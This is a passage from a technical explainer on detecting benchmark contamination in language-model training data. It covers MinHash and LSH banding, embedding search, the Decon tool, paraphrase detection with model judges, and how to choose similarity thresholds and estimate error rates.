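that band does not match              1 − s^r
none of the b bands match             (1 − s^r)^b
at least one band matches             1 − (1 − s^r)^b
```

With 20 bands of five hashes and s = 0.8, each band matches with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328. The chance that none of the 20 matches is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996. At s = 0.5, each band matches with probability 0.031, and the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.47.

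Dividing the same 100 hashes differently changes which pairs get through:

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.0001 |
| 0.4 | 0.186 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.802 | 0.059 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.249 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.679 |
| 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

Longer bands let through fewer unrelated pairs, but here they also miss a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8. The 20 bands of five are the better choice for that threshold, since calculating exact scores can eliminate the extra candidates. If all 968 million pairs had a similarity of 0.05, only about 6,000 would become candidates.

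More hashes make the cut-off sharper. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 hashes in 450 bands of 20, which gives a pair a 0.995 probability of becoming a candidate at a similarity of 0.8 and a 0.0004 probability at 0.5. They then computed the actual Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and, if it was above 0.8, the edit similarity, which also had to be above 0.8 for the pair to count as a match. Of the C4 examples that this method removed, 77% also contained a 50-token run that the suffix array had found elsewhere, but 23% did not, which is a good reason to use both methods on web text.

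### Nearest neighbours among embeddings

The searches described so far only find pairs that share words or characters. An embedding search can also find candidate pairs that share neither, because it looks for the vectors closest to each question's vector.

For a few benchmarks, a program can compare every pair of embeddings. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing 968 million pairs takes about a trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. Computing the embeddings usually takes longer than comparing them.

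Larger collections need an approximate search. One method first sorts the vectors into clusters, then searches only the clusters nearest to the item, so it can miss a neighbour just across a boundary. Another is a form of LSH that uses random planes through the origin. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. A cosine similarity of 0.985 corresponds to an angle of about 10 degrees and a probability of 0.94. For vectors at right angles, the probability is 0.5. With 20 bands of 10 planes each, the pair at 10 degrees is almost certain to become a candidate, while the pair at right angles has a 2% chance.

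Edit distance is a poor second stage here because it would reject the paraphrases that embeddings were meant to find. A person or a language model has to check the candidates instead.

### How Decon searches training data

*Olmo 3* describes Decon, a tool built on an inverted index. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) develops both Decon and the Olmo models.

The tool first indexes the n-grams of every benchmark question. It then looks up one n-gram at regular intervals through each training document. Nearly all lookups find nothing, so the index has two layers. The first quickly shows whether any benchmark contains the n-gram, and the second lists the matching questions and is used only if there are any.

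When a lookup succeeds, Decon stops skipping and checks every n-gram to the right and left. The items listed for the first hit form the "active set". At each position, Decon records which of these items also contain the next n-gram and counts a miss for the others. It removes an item from the active set at its eleventh miss, and stops checking outward when the set is empty or the document has no more n-grams.

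Suppose that the training document contains the ferry question with "will it need" instead of "does it need", and that the tool uses 3-grams. Expanding to the right would go like this:

```
cars per trip       first hit; the ferry item enters the active set
per trip how        hit
trip how many       hit
how many trips      hit
many trips will     miss 1
trips will it       miss 2
will it need        miss 3
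it need for         hit
need for 200        hit
for 200 cars        hit
```

Expanding to the left adds four more hits. The changed word causes three misses because three 3-grams contain it, so the allowance of 11 misses is enough for this edit and a few more like it. Without the allowance, the match would end at "how many trips" and leave out the rest of the question.

Some n-grams are so common that a hit on them rarely leads to a real match. Decon does not start an expansion from these "hot" n-grams. Instead, it moves forward one token at a time until it reaches a miss or a hit on a less common n-gram.

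The tool then scores the overlap between the matching part of the document, t, and the benchmark question, e:

O = Σ idf(x) for n-grams x in both t and e / Σ idf(y) for all n-grams y in e

Here idf is the inverse document frequency. With equal weights, the ferry question would score 11/14, or 0.79. The denominator includes only the question's n-grams, so the length of the training document doesn't lower the score. Decon never compares the two strings directly. Ai2 relies on the n-grams to preserve enough of the word order, and says it has not seen the false matches this could allow in theory.

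The answer and passage get scores of their own, and the final score is a weighted sum:

| The item has | Question | Answer | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question only | 1.00 | – | – |
| A question and an answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – |
| A question and a passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An earlier version of Decon handled DROP badly because this benchmark asks short questions about long passages, and separating the question, passage and answer helped. For multiple-choice items, Decon compares the full text of the answer rather than its letter. It looks for the answer and passage close to the matching question, so a stray "5" elsewhere in the document doesn't count.

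A match between short questions is weaker evidence of duplication, so the tool moves some of the question's weight to the other parts of the item. A question with fewer than 20 different n-grams has a confidence of 0.5 + 0.5 × (number of n-grams)/20. Ten n-grams give a confidence of 0.75, which reduces the question's weight in a question-and-answer item from 0.75 to 0.56. Items that are short overall also get a lower final score unless they match perfectly.

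*Olmo 3* also adjusts scores for length, because it says short texts should need stronger matches. But the formula as printed leaves scores unchanged up to a length of 20 and reduces them by a fifth from a length of 50 onward, which makes long matches harder to confirm instead.

In an example from its documentation, Ai2's Decon indexed the benchmarks in 39 seconds and searched 5.16 million training documents in another 176 seconds. It found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents. One of these documents contains a physics question about a silvered lens word for word, followed by the option "concave f 20 cm", while the benchmark's answer is "concave f 10 cm". Decon still reports the match because a strong match on a long, distinctive question is enough.

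When the tool searches in steps, it can miss a match if the steps are longer than the run of matching n-grams. This small risk matters most for short or heavily edited questions.

### How Reflection matched samples for Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's first model with downloadable weights. Its developers searched for test items in different ways at different stages of training.

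For the tasks used late in training, they represented each sample as a set of character 7-grams, found candidate pairs with MinHash and LSH, and computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair. The threshold for counting a pair as duplicates was 0.95 for two training samples and 0.80 if either sample belonged to an evaluation. The lower threshold is stricter because it excludes more training samples that resemble test items.

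A small edit can lower this score a lot, because each character can be in up to seven 7-grams. The normalised ferry question has 67 7-grams. If 40 cars is changed to 50, the two versions share 60 7-grams out of 74 in total, for a similarity of 0.81. They would match under the evaluation rule but not the ordinary one. Under the ordinary rule, a text with one character changed in the middle matches the original only if it has at least 279 characters. Changing "does" to "will" leaves the problem the same but lowers the similarity to 0.74, so the evaluation rule would miss this near-duplicate even though it matches the version with a different answer.

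Reflection notes that LSH can miss pairs above the threshold and that the exact check cannot recover them. Paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can also score low. If the ferry question appears word for word in a document with 10,000 different 7-grams, their Jaccard similarity is below 0.01.

For the much larger pretraining data, the developers avoided this last problem by measuring containment, the share of an evaluation sample's n-grams that also occur in the training document. They removed a document if it contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs in any evaluation sample. If each word counts as one token, a document containing two of the ferry question's four runs would be removed. Changing 40 to 50 still hides the copy, but changing 200 to 240, near the end, leaves two runs intact, so the search finds it.

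### From pairs to groups

The comparison produces a list of matching pairs, but duplicates often come in larger groups. Five copies of a question make ten pairs, even though removing four copies eliminates the duplication. Counting each pair as a duplicate would therefore overstate the repetition.

Matching pairs are hard to combine into groups because similarity is not transitive. For example, version A of the ferry question has 40 cars per trip and 200 cars in all, version B has 50 and 200, and version C has 50 and 300. A and B differ by one character, as do B and C, so each pair has a Levenshtein similarity of 0.986. A and C differ by two characters and have a similarity of 0.973. At a threshold of 0.98, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

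The simplest way to form groups is to link every matching pair and put all items connected by a chain of links into one group, called a connected component. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go in the same group, even if A and C don't match. Longer chains can join items that have little in common, since only directly linked pairs have to meet the threshold.

Lee and colleagues grouped their matches this way. Most of the groups in C4, about 1.8 million, contained two pages. But 280 had more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933, which makes over 31 billion possible pairs. Many of these pages came from templates, with only names, places or dates changed. Checking every pair in such a group would defeat the purpose of a candidate search. Beam's developers skipped the full edit-distance check for some highly repetitive groups.

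A stricter method requires every pair in a group to match, so A and C could not be together. Another method compares each new item with only one representative of each group, which is faster but makes the result depend on the order of the items. A and C both join B's group if B is the representative, but C starts its own group if A is. For benchmark questions, where groups are usually small, the stricter method seems safer.

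The choice of method also affects how many questions are removed. Keeping one question from the component {A, B, C} removes two, while removing only B leaves A and C, which don't match each other. Bordt and colleagues removed one question at random from each matching pair, so a chain like this could lose one question or two.

Removing duplicates also requires choosing which copy to keep. When the copies were in different splits, Lee and colleagues kept the one in the test or validation set and removed the one in the training set, which left the evaluation sets intact. Reflection ranked documents by source and quality, with a fixed rule for ties, so that running the program again would remove the same documents.

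Two benchmarks have no natural order that decides which copy of a shared question to delete. Huang and colleagues removed the shared questions from their own new benchmark and left the older one unchanged, which keeps its published scores comparable. If the copies have different official answers, a person needs to check which answer is right before deleting either, rather than choosing by age or at random.

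## Which duplicates does string matching miss, and do embeddings or language-model judges find them?

String matching compares wording, so it misses questions that pose the same problem in different words. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found such a pair in the MATH benchmark (*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, 2023). A training question asks, "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?", and a test question asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11. The answer to both is 81, but the longest run of words they share is "how many".

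### How rewording breaks up n-grams

A rewording can keep many of a question's words but leave no long run of them intact. GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems, has a question about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In a version that Yang and colleagues reworded, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three. All the numbers and most of the nouns are the same, but the longest shared runs are only four words, such as "muffins for her friends", so neither a search for 13-word runs nor an index of 5-word runs finds the match.

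Translating a question leaves little text for string matching to match except numbers and names. A change of notation, such as "3-digit" for "three-digit", can also break a run of text that would otherwise match.

A more general version of a problem may not mention the same things. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it with a training problem that asks for the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The two texts have hardly a phrase in common, but counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP task into the training problem.

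*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, acknowledges that its scan of the training data will not find paraphrased or translated benchmark items. The scan used Decon with runs of eight tokens instead of the default five. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a partial remedy for translations, which works only for those the developers make themselves. They searched web documents for benchmark items before translating the documents into 36 languages.

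### Training on reworded test questions

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on such rewordings raises benchmark scores. They had a strong language model reword each test question, checked the result with a detector such as n-gram overlap, and tried again if the detector flagged it. They then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on the reworded MMLU questions and tested it on the originals. Its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Training on Chinese translations of the questions raised it to 80.9%. Training on reworded GSM8K questions raised the same model's score on that benchmark from 28.7% to 95.3%.

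They also tested whether detectors could recognise the rewordings. For each of three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, sociology and US history), they made 100 pairs of a question and its rewording and 100 random pairs. They scored each method by F1, which penalises both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of duplicates caught, FP the number of random pairs flagged by mistake, and FN the number of duplicates missed. A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the range over the three subjects.

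| Method | Verbatim copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-gram | 0.82–1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, Multi-QA model | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.94–1.00 | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 1.00 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

The 10-gram results are zero partly because the rewording procedure was designed to discard versions that a detector could catch. They show that a rewording can escape the search, but they don't measure how often accidental rewordings do.

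Embedding checks caught most of these rewordings in English, so *Catch me if you can!*, the LMSYS research group's own summary of the work, goes too far in saying that n-gram and embedding checks both fail on them. But the Multi-QA model missed nearly all the translations, and the multilingual model scored 0.11 on reworded US history questions, so it must have missed at least 89 of the 100. No single cut-off suited every subject, because a value that worked for algebra missed rewordings in sociology.

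Yang and colleagues' own method, the "LLM decontaminator", uses embeddings only to make a shortlist. For each test item, it finds the k most similar training items and asks GPT-4 whether each is a rewording. This takes k GPT-4 calls per test item, however large the training set is. Its high F1 was measured on a fairly easy test, though, because random pairs seldom include closely related questions with different answers.

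On real training data, the method found rewordings of 21 of HumanEval's 164 programming tasks in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model wrote. It found rewordings of 26 in a sample of StarCoder-Data, even though, according to LMSYS, the developers had already removed files containing HumanEval's task descriptions or solutions. It also found rewordings of 79 MATH test questions, 1.6% of the test set, in MATH's own training split, like the pair about multiples of 11.

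### Comparing the structure of programs

Software can match programs that are worded differently without using a language model, because code has a grammar that software can parse. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, used Levenshtein similarity to pick the 500 closest stretches of training code for each benchmark solution, then compared these with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector for students' programs. Dolos compares syntax trees, which record a program's structure but not the names of its variables.

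For example, an MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different by comparing the length of the list with the length of the set of its elements. A function in the training data does the same with a variable named "graph". The two texts scored 79 out of 100 for similarity, but their syntax trees scored 93. A near-copy of another MBPP solution scored 91 on text but 0 on trees, because most of its lines were comments, which are not part of the tree. Riddell and colleagues therefore kept the higher of the two scores for each pair.

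This method can miss a program that solves the same task with a different structure, because edit distance will probably leave it off the shortlist, and Dolos would give it a low score anyway. The shortlist was necessary because a full search would have taken too long. Riddell and colleagues estimated that fully searching for MBPP in just the Python files of The Stack, an open collection of source code, would take 520,000 processor hours, or 59 years on one processor.

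### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran a larger search with embeddings and a judge. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, made up of 1% samples of two collections from Olmo 3's earlier training and all of three smaller collections used to teach it to follow instructions. Embedding the text with llama-embed-nemotron-8B took about two days on eight H100 graphics processors. They kept only pieces of text with 50 to 2,048 tokens, so they would have excluded a standalone copy of the 16-word ferry question before searching.

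They compared each benchmark item with about 350 million texts. For every MBPP and CodeForces item, they took the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of the five collections, then selected either the closest 100 or a random 100. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged each pair, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs that Flash had flagged.

One round of 100 texts per collection produces up to 128,500 pairs for MBPP's 257 test items. Judging the whole top 0.1% would have taken about 90 million calls.

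For MuSR, the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, and a manual review found no duplicates. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the search found mostly exact copies.

### Similar texts that are not duplicates

In Spiesberger and colleagues' sample, almost none of the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore have missed all the duplicates below it, and 15–40% of the pairs above it would have been different problems.

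In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on the same data. The table gives the percentage of each benchmark's items that each method flagged in Tülu 3, an open collection of training conversations. The n-gram method flagged an item if more than half of its tokens matched.

| Benchmark | Exact match | N-grams | Embeddings | Embeddings, then judge |
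|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0 | 0 | 100 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.15 | 83.0 | 4.4 |
| MATH | 0 | 0.30 | 52.6 | 5.3 |

For GSM8K, the judge confirmed only about one in twenty of the items that embeddings flagged. Word problems about prices and quantities resemble one another even when they need different calculations. In the security benchmarks that Weerawardhena and colleagues cared about most, shared jargon also makes different questions look similar. For example, embeddings matched a question about what could go wrong if a developer compares two strings with "==" in a security check to a training question about how "==" differs from "===" in JavaScript.

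Weerawardhena and colleagues' judge stage also missed real copies. Open-Platypus, another training set, openly includes MATH problems. Exact matching found 97.8% of MATH's items in it, but the judge confirmed only 91.0%, so it missed word-for-word copies of at least 6.8% of MATH's items.

Some developers add human review after the automated checks. For the instruction data of the small models in *IronLLM* (2026), a language model checked every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and then people inspected the results.

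### How often the judge is wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand and compared their labels with the judge's. The table shows how often the judge counted each kind of pair as a duplicate.

| Human label | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 100% | 100% (one pair) |
| Same task in different words | 100% | 96.5% |
| Training problem covers the test item and more | 69.6% | 83.5% |
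| Training problem covers only part of the test item | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Shared technique only | 0% | – |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge did best on plain rewordings and worst on training problems more general than the test item. For CodeForces, it missed seven of 23 such pairs (30.4%). With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 51%.

Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest texts per collection, as did 75.9% of CodeForces items (77.5% in an appendix). Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The single closest text was a duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so checking only that text (k = 1), as Yang and colleagues did for CodeAlpaca, would have found fewer than half of the affected problems.

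Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the judge misses duplicates and the search covered only part of the data. However, false positives inflate the figures. Each problem had up to 500 candidates and counts as duplicated if even one passes. If the two judges together wrongly accepted just 0.3% of pairs, about three-quarters of the problems would be counted as duplicated by chance. A check of 190 pairs can't rule out an error rate that small.

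False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the result. For MBPP, about 40% of the pairs from the top 0.1% were duplicates, far above the judge's error rate of about 5%. For CodeForces, 15.3% of the confirmed pairs were nearly verbatim. The 75.9% figure is less certain than the broader conclusion that duplicates are common.

A cheaper judge would allow a deeper search. Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models on Gemini's labels. The one for CodeForces found 107 of 128 duplicates in a validation set and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other pairs, so 97% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. But a quarter of the pairs in that set were duplicates. If only one pair in 100 were a duplicate, nearly half of the flagged pairs would be wrong at the same error rates.

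### What the published filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced the filters that several developers have described and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared 50-character string | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
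| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash at 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. The combined row also includes two methods designed for code, each of which removed about 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

The test makes the filters look somewhat worse than they are. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which may have removed some of the easy cases. Most of the CodeForces pairs have different problem statements and share only an algorithm, so we shouldn't expect comparisons of wording to find them. The low figures for MBPP are stronger evidence against the filters, because about a fifth of its pairs are ordinary paraphrases, and all the methods combined removed only 0.57% of the total.

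### Searching for phrases with changed words

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) describes a method that falls between exact search and embeddings of whole texts. It gives each word its own vector and looks for phrases whose words are close to those of the query, in the same order, while allowing for inserted and deleted words.

A ten-word phrase with ten possible substitutes for each word would have ten billion variants, too many to look up one by one. The program therefore builds the variants one word at a time and discards any beginning that never occurs in the training data. For "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics", keeps those that a suffix array finds in the data, extends each with words similar to "gold", and checks again before going on to "medal".

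Without insertions or deletions, the similarity of two phrases is:

1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1)

Here cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the i-th pair of words, and β is 10,000. The result is close to the similarity of the least similar pair. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. Each inserted or deleted word multiplies the score by a factor below 1, with a smaller penalty for words like "the".

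Yoneda and colleagues searched for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web text. They divided each question into all its runs of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of them had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and the soft search added 36, which they read one by one:

- They classed 18 as semantic contamination, but most of these are barely reworded. In at least six, the matching passages differ only in punctuation, so normalising the text would probably have been enough to find them.
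- Another 11 use the same template with new numbers. A MATH question gives two numbers' sum as 25 and their difference as 11, and asks for the larger number. The web page has 139 and 19, followed by a worked solution.
- The remaining seven are false positives. One pairs a question about the eigenvalues of a matrix with a question about sorting lists, apparently because both contain rows of small numbers in brackets.

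One of the 18 is doubtful. An item in ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, asks which form of energy can travel through a vacuum, but the matching web text asks which form "Cannot", although the question just before it in that text uses "can".

The small number of extra cases doesn't mean that paraphrases are rare, because the method works word by word. Yoneda and colleagues note that it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would probably also miss the reworded question about Janet's ducks, which changes the word order. The method is best suited to light edits, which it usually finds in under 0.3 seconds per phrase, using a 21.6-terabyte index.

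### Is a more general problem a duplicate?

A strict definition would count only near-copies, paraphrases and translations, including translations between programming languages. These make up about 27% of Spiesberger and colleagues' CodeForces pairs (about 312 of 1,150) and 30% of their MBPP pairs. The other pairs involve more general problems, logical complements (such as finding the odd numbers instead of the even ones), or different problems with the same algorithm. The 312 CodeForces pairs could cover at most two-thirds of the benchmark's 468 problems, and fewer if some problems have several duplicates.

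The judges' instructions were looser than the study's own test of sufficiency. The second judge had to decide whether the training problem provides "significant algorithmic insight required to solve a major part" of the test item, but such insight may not be enough to solve the whole item.

For MBPP, the first judge had to compare only the tasks, not any solutions. One accepted match for a task about the volume of a sphere is a single line of C-style code that gets the volume wrong because it computes 4/3 with integer division, which gives 1.

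*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for an even broader definition that counts any related information sufficient to point the model to the right answer, including fragments of solutions and records of discussions. The argument has some force, because a score is supposed to show how a model handles questions it hasn't seen, and exposure to a close variant of a test item can undermine that as much as exposure to a copy. In Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, semantic duplicates of MuSR items raised scores about as much as exact copies did.

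A broad definition of a duplicate also covers ordinary learning material. Kadane's algorithm, for example, is the standard way to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, and a programmer who had never seen it would be poorly trained. Many MBPP tasks are just as basic. One asks for a function that removes the odd numbers from a list, and any large collection of code will contain something equivalent. Every MBPP item has a duplicate partly because the exercises are so common. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a developer may want a model to have practised every common task, but they argue that its scores then no longer rest on the usual separation of training and test data.

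Researchers also disagree about how to treat questions whose numbers have been changed. Yang and colleagues found a pair of GSM8K problems that differ only in the names and numbers. They suspect that training on such pairs teaches a model to memorise solutions, but leave open whether this counts as contamination. Yoneda and colleagues labelled similar cases differently. They classed "What is 123 / 8?" and a page about 163/4 as a shared template, but when a question about the greatest common divisor of 25 and 55 matched a page that works it out for 30 and 56, they called the match a false positive.

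When a training problem is more general than a test problem, a sensible way to judge whether they are duplicates is by how much work the test problem still takes for a model that can solve the training one. A program that lists all the elements two lists share needs only one more check to say whether they share any, so calling that pair a duplicate seems right. With the binary string, the model still has to think of counting 0s as +1 and 1s as −1, which may be the hardest part. Spiesberger and colleagues labeled both pairs "subset". They report the forms of duplication separately for the confirmed pairs, so readers can leave out those they consider ordinary practice. The same breakdown for the number of affected test items would show how much the 75.9% depends on the definition of a duplicate.

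## Where should the threshold be set, and how often is a match wrong?

Raising the similarity threshold reduces false positives (unrelated pairs flagged as duplicates) but increases false negatives (true duplicates that the search misses). Recall is the share of true duplicates that the search flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are true duplicates. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated items that the search flags.

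Which error matters more depends on what people do with the matches. A developer with a million training examples can discard a few thousand clean ones with little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. Deleting good questions from a 500-item benchmark does more damage. Anyone publishing an overlap rate needs to know both error rates, because false positives raise the overlap rate and false negatives lower it.

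Researchers mostly choose a threshold by testing it on labelled examples, planting copies for the search to find, or checking whether the flagged items raised a model's score.

### Labelled examples

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, built a set of 3,092 contaminated and 3,000 clean questions to tune the filter for their training data. They took the contaminated questions from three mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Some are exact copies, and others add an introduction such as "Please help me solve this problem", use a few synonyms and rename variables, or change the punctuation and sentence order. They wrote the clean questions themselves.

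Their filter discards a training question if its Indel similarity to a test question is at least 75%, or if the two share a run of 13 tokens. It missed 12 of the 3,092 contaminated questions and wrongly discarded about 42 clean ones (1.4%). Lowering the similarity threshold or shortening the required run produced many more false positives.

The filter caught 99.6% of contaminated questions, a measure usually called recall, and kept 98.6% of clean questions, which is its true negative rate. Guha and colleagues use "true negative rate" for the 99.6% figure.

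The paper's formula for Indel similarity is also unusual because it divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the longer string instead of the average length of the two strings. When a longer text contains a 120-character question, the two score at least 75% under the printed formula if the text is at most 160 characters long, and under the standard formula if it is at most 200. Anyone copying the 75% threshold should check which formula the code uses.

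The reported error rates are probably somewhat too low, because Guha and colleagues measured them on the same questions they used for tuning. The altered copies also include no translations or thorough rewordings, so the 99.6% applies only to fairly light edits.

### When duplicates are rare

About half of the questions in that test set are contaminated, so 98.7% of the flagged ones are true matches. Duplicates are usually much rarer in real data. If 1% of 100,000 questions are duplicates, the same filter gives:

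```
duplicates flagged         1,000 × 0.996   =     996
clean questions flagged   99,000 × 0.014   =   1,386
precision                    996 / 2,382   =     42%
```

When 1% of questions are duplicates, more than half of the matches are wrong, even though the filter makes few mistakes on either duplicates or non-duplicates. Precision would be 89% if 10% of questions were duplicates, and 7% if 0.1% were. To reach 90% precision at the 1% rate, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11%.

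The false positives also inflate the overlap rate, since the filter flags 2.4% of the questions when only 1% are duplicates. If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects this:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

Here p is the true share of duplicates, q is the share flagged, f is the false-positive rate and r is recall. With the figures above, p comes out at 1%, as it should. But 42 errors in 3,000 questions are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 1.0% to 1.9%, so the true share could be between 0.5% and 1.4%.

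The 1.4% is a rate per question. A rate per pair has to be far lower, because 44,000 questions make 968 million pairs. Even one false match per million pairs would produce almost 1,000 wrong matches.

### Choosing the clean examples

The measured false-positive rate depends heavily on which non-matching pairs are used in the test. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) compared ways of matching company names. One method, which compared three-character runs weighted by TF-IDF, wrongly matched 0.0% of random pairs but 4.6% of pairs that shared a distinctive word. A candidate search mostly sends similar-looking pairs to the final matching step, so testing that step on random pairs makes it seem more accurate than it is.

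Recent questions are another good source of clean examples. Anand (2026) used them in *How Much Is Left Matters* to check a memorisation test in which a model has to continue a benchmark problem from its first part. The tester compares the continuation with the real ending using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest common subsequence, and takes 0.75 or more as a sign of memorisation.

Anand tried this on seven models with 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When the models received 60% of each problem, 2.1% of the continuations reached the threshold, and when they received 80%, 13.1% did. Half of the problems came from the 2026 competition, which was held after all seven models were released. Even on these, 6.2% of the continuations matched the ending exactly when the models received 80% of the problem. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n",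 which may be all that is left to guess. Anand recommends publishing the main result together with the false-positive rate on recent questions of the same style.

The most realistic test uses pairs from the data to be filtered. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) compared 16 sets of mathematics training problems with six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the similarity scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third review settled the others. The table gives results for 146 pairs that Xin kept out of tuning, weighted to represent all the candidates they came from.

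| A pair counts as a match if it has | Precision | Recall among candidates | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| The same text or enough shared n-grams | 70% | 30% | 1.7% |
| Any of these, or a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% | 1.8% |
| The same with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% | 5.7% |
| The same with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% | 67.7% |
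| Approval from a rule that includes a language-model judge | 98% | 98% | 0.2% |

The n-gram rule wrongly flags only 1.7% of the distinct pairs, but 30% of its matches are wrong because only about one in nine candidate pairs is a true duplicate. Recall here covers only the duplicates that the candidate search found.

Xin had planned to use the lowest cosine threshold that reached 90% precision on the other 448 pairs. No threshold could have done so, because every cosine rule also accepted whatever the n-gram rule accepted. On those pairs, the n-gram rule alone produced a weighted total of 285 false positives, against about 235 true duplicates in all, so even a perfect embedding check would have brought precision to only 45%. This failure doesn't rule out a cosine threshold reaching 90% by itself.

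For a separate sample of training problems, reviewers examined every candidate match. At a cosine threshold of 0.80, the filter would have removed 59 of these problems, 52 of them wrongly. Xin counts a problem with new numbers as a different problem, so fewer of these removals would be wrong under a broader definition of a duplicate. The filter removes 16,067 of all 1.67 million training problems, or just under 1%. A developer might accept that loss, but 16,067 would be a poor estimate of the number of contaminated problems.

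Thresholds don't transfer well between kinds of text. For Xin's mathematics problems, even 0.80 was far too low. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) used the same embedding model to look for contamination in a fact-checking benchmark, and tested every threshold on 180 claims that two people had labelled. Agreement was highest, at 82.2%, with a threshold of around 0.6. A second embedding model reached only 75.6% at that threshold.

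### Planted copies

*Agents-as-Peers* compared its 420 model-written questions with MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, about 6.8 million pairs in all. It counted a question as a possible duplicate if it reached any one of three thresholds: 0.80 for TF-IDF cosine similarity, 0.90 for the token-sort ratio or 0.85 for embedding cosine similarity.

To check the program, they added five questions copied word for word from each benchmark. The program found all 15 and gave them perfect scores. This is a useful check for bugs, but it barely tests the thresholds, since an exact copy would pass at any of them. Planting edited copies, as Guha and colleagues did, also tests the threshold.

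Planted copies also can't reveal false positives, which were a serious problem for this screen at first. It originally used the token-set ratio, which gives a perfect score when all the words of one text occur in the other. The program therefore matched the model-written question "What comes next in the sequence: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8?" with "8 + 8 ÷ 2 + 2 =". After normalisation, the only distinct "words" in the second question are 8 and 2, and the first question contains both. Errors like this raised the number of possible MMLU duplicates from 1 to 17, yet all 15 planted copies would still have passed. The researchers switched to the token-sort ratio, which gives the example pair a score of only 0.20.

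The final version flagged five pairs as possible duplicates:

- "What is the largest desert in the world?" appears word for word in TruthfulQA.
- Two questions about trains travelling towards each other matched the same GSM8K problem, in which two trains leave a station in opposite directions. The speeds are different, and so is the quantity to find.
- The question about the 2024 presidential election matched TruthfulQA's question about the 2032 election.
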